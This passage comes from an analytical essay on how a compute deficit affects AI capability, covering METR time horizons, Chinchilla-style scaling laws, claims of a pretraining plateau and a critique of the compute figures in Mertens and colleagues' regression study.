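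Other aspects of the same danger have no obvious ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues mention the number of targets an attacker can hit, the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders. Thresholds can also rise. If defenders use better models to find and fix software flaws first, an attacker needs a stronger model too, and one that only reaches last year's threshold may be of little use.

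### When being ahead is what counts

In a direct contest, a developer's result depends on its rival's model as well as its own. The convergence math does not cover this case because it treats performance as a function of one developer's compute alone. If a government awards contracts to the highest-scoring model, the leader can win every contract, even when the scores are nearly identical.

Games between AI systems are a less extreme case, because the weaker side sometimes wins. Studies of board games find that a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength in chess, rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The odds of winning are therefore a power of the compute ratio. With an exponent of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, a tenfold ratio gives the leader odds of about 3 to 1, and a hundredfold ratio gives 10 to 1. If the ratio stays at ten, the odds stay at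 about 3 to 1, however good both players become.

Two AI players of unequal strength could both be unbeatable by humans. A cheap smartphone can now defeat the world chess champion, so an expensive chess computer is no better for that purpose. Its advantage remains only against other computers. In some games even that advantage may eventually disappear, because two players that approach perfect play leave each other no mistakes to exploit.

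A country that wants AI to do a fixed job, such as translating documents, can largely escape the effects of a compute deficit by waiting. Waiting helps a country much less if it wants to defeat an opponent whose AI is also improving.

### How long convergence takes

A theorem about the long run is compatible with a large gap for many years. On any measure with a ceiling, two developers that start level first move apart, and harder tasks produce larger gaps that take longer to close. In the illustration based on METR's trend, the gap in success rates peaks at about 10 percentage points in 2025 for four-minute tasks, at 34 points in 2026 for one-hour tasks, and at 47 points around the start of 2028 for four-hour tasks. In 2027, someone who looked only at four-hour tasks would see the frontier developer's lead growing.

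Fogelson and colleagues show that if compute grows more slowly, as a power of time rather than exponentially, measures with a ceiling still converge, but later than these dates. They also point out that a compute gap can keep growing only while revenue pays for it. If customers stop paying more for better models, the leader's spending will level off and the compute ratio may start to fall.

In the long run, the speed of convergence depends almost entirely on the follower. Once the frontier developer has removed nearly all of its reducible loss, the gap is the reducible loss the follower has left. That gap halves about every 3.3 years if the follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year, and about every 6.5 years if it only doubles each year.

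This matters because the follower may not get the leader's software. Both MIT studies assume that better algorithms reach everyone, and in their model algorithms contribute more to the meek developer's progress than cheaper hardware does. Fogelson and colleagues accept that companies keep some methods and data to themselves. They correctly point out that convergence still happens as long as *some* progress is shared, but it could take decades.

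Secrecy may also matter more as AI takes over AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much research has sped up at one leading company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusions that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it could help other AI developers move faster. If the best models produce the best methods and those methods stay inside the company, software progress will add to a leader's advantage instead of eroding it.

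### How far to trust the time horizon

The claim that gaps widen in the terms people care about depends heavily on the time horizon, the best-known AI measure without a ceiling. Researchers have criticised the time horizon on several grounds, some of which matter more than others when comparing developers.

Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI varies with the time a person needs, rather than assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily outside that range. A tenfold ratio of compute, which implies a 2.8-fold ratio of horizons, might therefore matter very little if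 the follower's horizon is five minutes and the leader's is 14 minutes, but much more if they are five hours and 14 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, and they find that METR's figures closely match their own estimates of the models' underlying ability. But METR's tasks run only to about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. A small advantage in ability would produce an enormous gap in hours if month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, but only a modest gap if they are much more difficult. A projected gap of thousands of hours, like the one for 2033 above, lies entirely in this unmeasured range.

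Measurements at the top of the current range are also very imprecise. Cotra reports that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge it. A 2.8-fold difference between two such models would be too small to detect reliably. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The results had also become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less.

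Errors that affect every model alike matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Because such an error multiplies every horizon by the same factor, the ratio between two developers' horizons should be more reliable than the difference in hours. The lag in months should also be more reliable, since it depends on the order in which models reach a given level.

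The remaining doubt is whether horizons on METR's tasks carry over to ordinary work. Most of these tasks involve software, come with clear instructions and can be scored automatically, and METR has found that models do worse on messier ones. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued for some capabilities, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

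*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Dividing every developer's horizon by the same factor would leave the ratio between a leader and a follower unchanged. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. If the horizon on real work also responds less to compute, the widening gap in METR's hours exaggerates the effect of a compute deficit. With half the elasticity, the leader's horizon would be about 1.7 times as long as that of a developer with a tenth of the compute, rather than 2.8 times.

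## Returns to pretraining and the claim of a plateau

Researchers have measured the returns to compute more carefully for pretraining than for any other use of chips. In late 2024 many people concluded that these returns had run out. If they were right, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would lose much less than the last two sections assumed. But people use "plateau" to mean ordinary diminishing returns, a real flattening of the curve, or a decision by developers to use their compute for something else. Each has a different effect on the value of a denied chip.

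### The scaling law

Across a very wide range of sizes, the prediction error, or loss, of a pretrained language model follows a simple formula:

**L = L0 + A × C^−α**

C is training compute, and researchers estimate A and α by training many models of different sizes. L0 is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, because even a perfect model can't predict every next word of a text. The loss above L0 is called the reducible loss.

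With an exponent of 0.155, each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the remaining reducible loss, and a tenfold increase removes 30%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or nearly 90, times the compute, and cutting it to a quarter takes about 7,700 times.

These factors are very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.18, halving the reducible loss would take 47 times the compute, and with 0.13 it would take about 200 times. In *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws*, a review of this research, Dwyer (2026) warns against treating such exponents as universal constants, because they depend on the models and on how researchers estimate them.

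### Balancing model size and data

A developer can use pretraining compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. With fixed compute, a developer that doubles its model's size must halve the number of training tokens.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. It recommended training very large models on a fairly modest amount of text and stopping long before the loss levelled off. Early flagship models fit this recipe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion,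 had only one or two training tokens per parameter.

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this was a poor use of compute. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. It was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that became the usual rule of thumb.

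Their formula separates the effects of size and data:

**L = L0 + P / N^a + Q / D^b**

P and Q are constants. The middle term is the loss from limited model size, and the last term is the loss from limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at about 0.339 and b at about 0.285. If a developer always picks the best N and D for its budget, this formula reduces to the simpler one, with α = ab / (a + b), or 0.155.

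A developer with a tenth of the compute should cut both model size and training data to roughly a third. With a tenth of Chinchilla's compute, that means about 22 billion parameters and 440 billion tokens, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion and 1.4 trillion.

### What each kind of plateau would mean

Diminishing returns are part of the scaling law, so smaller gains from each extra chip don't by themselves mean that scaling has failed. The benefit of one more chip is proportional to C^−1.155, where C is the developer's compute. An extra chip therefore reduces loss about 14 times as much for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute as it does for the leader, which makes denying chips to the follower more effective. But each chip matters less as both developers grow, so a government has to deny more chips every year to keep the same compute ratio, though the lag in months is unaffected.

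A real flattening would be more serious, and scarce data is the most likely cause. When a developer has balanced size and data as well as it can, limited data accounts for about 54% of its reducible loss and limited size for the other 46%. If it then runs out of new text, extra compute can only make the model larger, which leaves the 54% untouched:

| Compute | Reducible loss if data grows too | Reducible loss if data is fixed |
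|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 70% | 75% |
| 100 | 49% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 59% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 54% |

Under this formula, no amount of compute would halve the loss once data had run out. The reducible loss of a follower with 100 units of compute would be only about 9% higher than that of a leader with 1,000, instead of 43% higher. Denying chips would then do little to hold back the follower's pretraining.

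It is hard to say how close developers are to that point. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, about 54 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in mid-2026. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run would reach that size in two and a half years. Many developers use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, the text would last a year and a half.

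Much of that text may also be useless. Caputo notes that leading models seemed to train on only about 15 trillion tokens, and that their developers were apparently already having difficulty. By the 20-token rule, 15 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. If no other text was worth using, data would have started to limit training at about the scale developers had reached by then.

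Developers can make limited data go further, however. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which re-examined Hoffmann and colleagues' work, mentions research in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data. Developers can also use existing models to write new training text. That takes compute, so a shortage of human text could make chips more valuable for producing data while making them less valuable for pretraining.

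When developers shift spending away from pretraining, outsiders can mistake the shift for flattening returns, because in both cases the largest pretraining runs stop growing. If the scaling law still holds, a developer can always use its next chip for pretraining and get the expected return, so when it chooses another use, it presumably expects a better return there. The chip is therefore worth at least as much as before, and so is denying it to a rival, whereas flattening returns would make both worth less.

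Comparing a larger pretraining run with the trend from smaller ones can distinguish these cases. The larger model should be worse than the trend predicts if the curve has flattened. If spending has only moved away from pretraining, the model should still match the trend, but the same money would buy more capability elsewhere.

### From disappointing runs to GPT-5

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. Anthropic had also removed its planned Opus 3.5 model from its website and, according to the Bloomberg report that Willison (2024) quotes, called this a marketing decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that scaling laws were empirical regularities rather than laws of the universe, and that he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain.

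Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that month that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December, he explained that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He was therefore predicting a real flattening caused by scarce data. The news reports gave no figures for loss or compute, so readers could not tell whether the disappointing models performed worse than the trend predicted or were just not worth their cost.

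OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the first good public test of the plateau claim. It used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. In remarks collected in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect explained that no single cluster was large enough, so the company had to spread the run over several. He named fault tolerance as a requirement for the next tenfold increase. Some of the difficulty of scaling at this time was therefore an engineering problem, unrelated to how much models improve with more compute.

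The model was also expensive. Lockwood's price comparison shows OpenAI charging $75 per million input tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o, and $150 per million output tokens, ten times the price. Customers were unimpressed. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

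But a model can be a poor product and still follow the trend of improvement with compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated that trend from eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months in 2024, so differences in method should have been small. Extrapolating from them, tmychow found that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as a tenfold increase in compute would predict. Developers had simply found ways to improve their models with less compute in later stages of training.

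This is useful evidence that returns to pretraining compute haven't flattened, but it isn't conclusive. GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4 and presumably benefited from better data and methods as well as more compute. If better data and methods produced part of the improvement, compute produced less than the trend predicts, and its returns could have flattened somewhat.

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which seemed to confirm that scaling was over. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and that trend would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new techniques for training models to reason. Until about September 2024, most language models had used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new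 techniques made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance.

Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would produce an equally good model for about a ninth of the total. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

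According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Post-training at that scale required a lot of testing and high-quality training tasks, and rivals were already ahead in coding. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company was using more compute overall in the year its flagship training run shrank.

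In October 2025, Ord wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pretraining had "stalled out". That was a fair description of the largest successful models at the time. Epoch AI noted that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. But Epoch AI expected the stall to be short, because further growth in post-training would soon require a much larger total training budget. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, as one estimate suggested, the two are equal after eight months. Another tenfold increase in post-training then multiplies the total budget by more than five. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

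### The return of larger models

That prediction was right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it came from its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI has not published the total compute, but even if the chips were only as fast as H100s, 100,000 running for three months at 40% of their rated speed would do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times the estimate for GPT-5.

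Anthropic had already moved in the same direction. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that pretraining was still giving gains and that RL now scaled in a similar way. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft in which Anthropic described a new tier of models, larger and more expensive than its Opus models. The draft appears to have been about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April.

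In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its own version of the ECI and found that progress leading up to the model was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released soon afterwards in the smaller tier, was close to the old trend. Both results are what one would expect if model size still affected capability.

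Anthropic, however, attributes the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers and doesn't mention size. The company wanted to know whether AI had accelerated its research, so it compared human work with AI work rather than methods with scale. The score for Mythos Preview is also very uncertain, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to challenge it. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the jump came from a larger pretraining run.

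OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets" on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, compared with 162 for OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That four-point gain, too, reflects the combined effect of everything OpenAI changed.

By late 2026, developers were clearly scaling up training runs again. They had diverted compute to post-training for a year or two, while a small amount of it could improve models unusually far. This fits a temporary shift in spending much better than it fits a limit on the gains from scaling. Companies that raise money to build data centres have an obvious interest in saying that scale still works, but they have also committed a great deal of their own compute on the belief that it does.

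A mild flattening is harder to rule out. As the earlier table shows, a developer that had just run out of new data would cut its reducible loss by 25% rather than 30% with ten times the compute. Nobody outside the company could detect such a small difference in a model that also had new methods and far more RL. The exponent of 0.155 comes from models much smaller than today's, and no leading developer has published a curve showing whether it still holds.

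### The "scaling wall" on MMLU-Pro

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, December 2025) argues from test scores that returns to scale have collapsed. It estimates how accuracy on MMLU-Pro rises with training compute, using an S-shaped curve anchored to two models, Meta's Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOP and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 at about 10^25. The curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 FLOP and levels off near 95%. Its slope falls from 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute at 10^25 FLOP to three points at 10^26 and less than one beyond 10^27. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to artificial general intelligence, for which the paper uses a score of 90% as a proxy.

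Most of this result comes from the ceiling on the test. Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly triple with every tenfold increase in compute. Its accuracy would rise from 50% to 75%, then to 90%, 96% and 99%. The gains would shrink from 25 points to about two and look like a plateau, even though the underlying improvement is steady.

Shukla tried several other families of curve and took their close agreement at high compute as a sign that the result was robust. But the curves named in the paper, such as the Gompertz and Richards curves, all level off too, so they would show a plateau whether or not there was one. Two anchor points are also too few to establish where a curve levels off, so the ceiling near 95% is largely an assumption.

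The inputs also have problems. Shukla uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula that is the exponent for model size. With 0.34, halving the reducible loss takes less than eight times the compute, instead of nearly 90 times, so the curve approaches its ceiling much too quickly. The compute figure for Llama 3 70B also looks wrong. Meta trained the model's 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the figure in the paper. Anthropic has not disclosed the training compute for Claude 4.1.

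Progress looks much larger on harder tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.6%, by OpenAI's figures. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra scored 88.0% and Sol 55.9%. On Terminal-Bench Science, they scored 64.6% and 22.4%. Better methods and more RL probably explain much of the improvement, so it can't be used to measure the returns to pretraining. But it does make a plateau in AI capability an unlikely explanation for small gains on tests where scores are already close to the maximum.

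Shukla's conclusion holds for people who only need the abilities MMLU-Pro measures. For them, a tenfold increase in compute or a chip shortage now makes very little difference.

### If pretraining stopped driving progress

Caputo argues that if pretraining reached a plateau and progress came to depend on new algorithms or more data, chips would no longer be the essential input, and export controls on them would be "useless". Caputo also argues that once leading companies could gain nothing from larger pretraining runs, they would buy fewer of the chips suited to them. Those chips would become cheap and plentiful, so many more developers could train models up to the limit of what pretraining allows, and governments might find it impossible to keep chips from them. Chinese companies would then be less handicapped by their shortage of compute.

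This follows only if compute has no other use of similar value, and it has several. Developers need chips for RL, experiments, producing synthetic data and running models. Caputo recognises much of this and suggests that companies will look for new forms of scaling, such as longer reasoning at inference or automated research, in which those with the most compute would keep their advantage. These new forms of scaling could also create another bottleneck for governments to control.

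Epoch AI estimates that about nine-tenths of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to work other than final training runs, including scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Some of those experiments were surely preparation for larger pretraining runs, but a company that abandoned such runs would still have had plenty of other uses for its chips. The fall in demand that Caputo considered possible has not happened. OpenAI's compute budget grew while its flagship training run shrank, and a year later it was carrying out its largest training run yet.

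Caputo's argument is more convincing if it is limited to a brief period. In Epoch AI's illustration, reasoning techniques cut the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4.5 from $202 million to $22 million. A follower that learned those techniques could have matched GPT-4.5 with about a ninth of its training compute, so for a while a tenfold deficit mattered less than usual. That opportunity shrank as the leaders also scaled up post-training.

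A move away from pretraining could still weaken controls that target only the largest training clusters. A large pretraining run needs a large number of closely connected chips, but a developer can spread inference over many smaller data centres, and these controls would miss much of that compute. A limit on the total number of chips would still restrict it.

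## What comparisons across released models show

Outsiders can estimate how scores rise with training compute by comparing released models, though they can't rerun a frontier company's training with a tenth of the chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their paper, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examines whether leading companies owe their position to compute or to methods that others lack. They conclude that scale accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

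The regression gives a useful estimate of how much a tenfold compute deficit lowers performance on one test. The 80–90% figure does not measure that effect, though it is easy to misread it that way.

### From compute to a test score

The test is MMLU-Pro, and Mertens and colleagues first adjust the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. To allow for the test's ceiling, they then convert each score y into log-odds, a step known as the logit transformation:

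**logit(y) = ln[y / (1 − y)]**

A model that scores 80% has odds of 4 to 1 of answering correctly, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. At 95% the odds are 19 to 1 and the log-odds 2.94. Log-odds have no maximum, so a straight line can describe how they rise with the logarithm of compute. The fitted equation is

**logit(y) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + model effect**

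C is training compute, calculated with the usual formula 6 × N × D, where N is model size and D is the number of training tokens. The period effect measures improvements that all developers share, across three periods of nine to 12 months. The developer effect is a company's usual advantage over others at the same compute, and the model effect is whatever remains.

Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The period effect rose by 0.69 between the first period and the last, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

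### What a tenfold deficit costs

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2, so a tenfold deficit divides them by 2.2. With that deficit, a model that would have scored 80% scores about 64%, because its odds fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1. A model that would have scored 95% scores about 90%, which is only five points lower but means twice as many mistakes.

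The slope of 0.79 has a standard error of 0.19. Across the usual 95% interval, the score of 80% could fall to anywhere between 56% and 73%. The slope also varies a great deal with the choice of models:

| Models | Slope | 80% falls to | 95% falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.79 | 64% | 90% |
| 122 from major developers | 0.89 | 62% | 89% |
| The smaller 61 of these | 1.10 | 57% | 86% |
| The larger 61 of these | 0.47 | 71% | 92% |

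The last row is the most relevant to frontier competition and implies the smallest loss. Returns to compute may really be lower for large models, but the compute figures for these models are also the least reliable, and random errors in them would flatten the estimated slope. With a flatter slope, it takes more compute to match a given improvement in methods, so the estimate of shared progress among the larger models is about 51-fold instead of 7.5-fold.

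### Where the 80–90% comes from

Mertens and colleagues split the fitted log-odds of the best model in a period into contributions from compute, shared progress, the developer and the individual model. Compute accounts for 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own group, describes this as 80 to 90 percent of performance being "explained by scale alone".

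The same regression predicts that GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%, would have scored about 71% with a tenth of the compute. By this estimate, a developer that lost nine-tenths of its chips would keep most of its performance.

The share of performance attributed to compute also depends on the baseline it is measured from. The published coefficients reproduce both shares if the baseline is a model trained with about 10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the compute used for Llama 2 70B. No plausible export control would push a country's developers back that far. With a baseline of 10^22 FLOP, compute's share is about 52% for Llama 2 70B and 81% for GPT-4.5.

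The change between the two models is more informative because it does not depend on such a starting point. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Compute therefore contributed more than the net improvement, but it grew about 5,000-fold, or nearly four tenfold increases. A rival with a tenth of the compute would be only one tenfold increase behind.

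Across all 809 models, compute varies less and explains 32% of the variation in scores. Developer effects explain 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% comes from differences between individual models that the regression cannot explain.

### Efficiency differences larger than the deficit

Mertens and colleagues estimate that the most efficient developers need up to 61 times less compute than a comparison group of small developers to get the same score. Efficiency varies almost as much within a single company. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and period.

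With this much variation, a comparison of one pair of models is weak evidence about the returns to compute. If the model effects follow a bell curve, a model would outscore another from the same developer and period that had ten times the compute about one time in eight. This makes it less surprising that GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 nearly tied despite an elevenfold difference in compute.

Efficiency matters most below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach an adjusted score of 15% fell 50-fold over the sample period, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Across all developers, including smaller ones, it fell about 8,000-fold. A compute deficit therefore does little to stop a developer from reaching capabilities that the leaders reached some time ago.

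Some of this efficiency depends on compute that the data leave out. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training it on the larger model's outputs, but the 10^21.4 FLOP listed for Minitron covers only the last step. Microsoft, whose models measure as about 60 times as efficient as the comparison group's, trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Epoch AI, in an essay with writers from Google DeepMind, points out that distillation and synthetic data can use a lot of compute and improve capability, so pretraining compute is a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

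### The figure for DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the obvious test of whether a Chinese developer can make up for scarce chips with better methods. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the small developers, the lowest figure for any major developer in the study. Their estimates are about 7 times for Alibaba's Qwen and 10 times for OpenAI. The DeepSeek estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 8.

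It is also probably too low. The study puts DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula gives if all 671 billion of the model's parameters process every token. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so only some of its parameters process each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts that number at 37 billion. With 37 billion parameters and the 14.8 trillion training tokens given in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighteenth of the study's figure.

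The amount of hardware time used confirms the lower number. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Even running at their full rated speed for 8-bit numbers, the chips would have performed only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in that time.

This error affects one of the study's main checks, in which Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the proprietary models whose compute figures came from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that publishes its own estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best model of the last period, and compute still made the largest contribution to the improvement since Llama 2 70B, at 1.5 log-odds. With the corrected figure, DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and compute's contribution falls to about 0.5.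 That is less than the 0.7 from shared progress and only a quarter of the actual rise from 30% to 73%.

DeepSeek matched much of the frontier's improvement on this test with a small increase in compute, presumably by combining its own methods with other people's. A complete correction would require re-estimating the regression, which could also change the slope.

### Other errors in the compute figures

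The main result has a similar problem, this time with the compute figure for GPT-4.5, which the study puts at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, those chips would perform between 1.2 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the study's figure is at least seven times too high. If GPT-4.5 instead took ten times as much compute as GPT-4, compute's contribution to the 2.5 log-odds improvement since Llama 2 70B falls from 2.9, which is more than the whole improvement, to 1.9, which still makes it the largest factor.

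Better estimates are hard to find. Epoch AI has also listed GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure inferred from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such figures are useful for identifying models that might exceed a legal threshold, but using them in a regression of scores on compute is circular, because the compute was itself estimated from scores.

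The sample's 809 observations are also not all independent. The researchers found training-data sizes for 211 base models, and 770 of the leaderboard's models are versions of these. Many observations therefore share the same compute figure but have different fine-tuning.

### Why the slope may not be the effect of losing chips

Companies with more compute also tend to have better researchers and data. The developer effects remove any such advantage that stays constant, but if a company improves its methods while it buys more chips, the estimated effect of compute includes some of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues got very similar results with finer controls for time, including quarterly effects, but those controls capture only the changes that all developers share.

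Companies' decisions about which models to release can bias the slope in the other direction. A company has little reason to release a small model unless it is unusually good for its size, but it may release a disappointing large model because training it cost so much. Small models would then look better than they typically are, and extra compute would look less useful than it is. The eight Llama 3 models that tmychow used come closer to a proper experiment.

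Even if the slope is exactly right, the regression omits one effect of a chip shortage. It estimates how capability changes when a developer's training run shrinks but its efficiency stays fixed. A shortage also cuts the experiments through which developers find efficient methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that both OpenAI and Chinese companies use only a small share of their research and development compute for final training runs.

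If a tenfold compute deficit also leaves the follower with methods only a third as efficient as the leader's, the combined deficit is equivalent to a thirtyfold one, and the score of 80% falls to 55% instead of the 64% expected from the compute deficit alone. The additional loss is smaller if the follower can copy published methods. The regression can't be used to tell which case is closer to the truth, because it treats "secret sauce" as an alternative to compute when some of it may be a product of compute.

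### Other tests and newer models

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Compute's share of frontier performance fell from 75% to 73% over the period. Shared progress was worth an 11-fold increase in compute, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer widened from 41-fold to 186-fold. Developers who concentrated on mathematics could apparently make up for a large compute deficit.

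A simpler comparison gives losses of a similar size. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that each tenfold increase in training compute added about 17 percentage points on MATH Level 5, and about 12 on GPQA Diamond for models above 10^24 FLOP. Newer models did better than older ones with the same compute, so a follower using current methods could recover some of those points.

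*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute, rather than the average score. It uses about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,400 newly tested open-weight models released up to March 2026. This score also follows an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. Much of the data comes from the same leaderboard that Mertens and colleagues used, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation.

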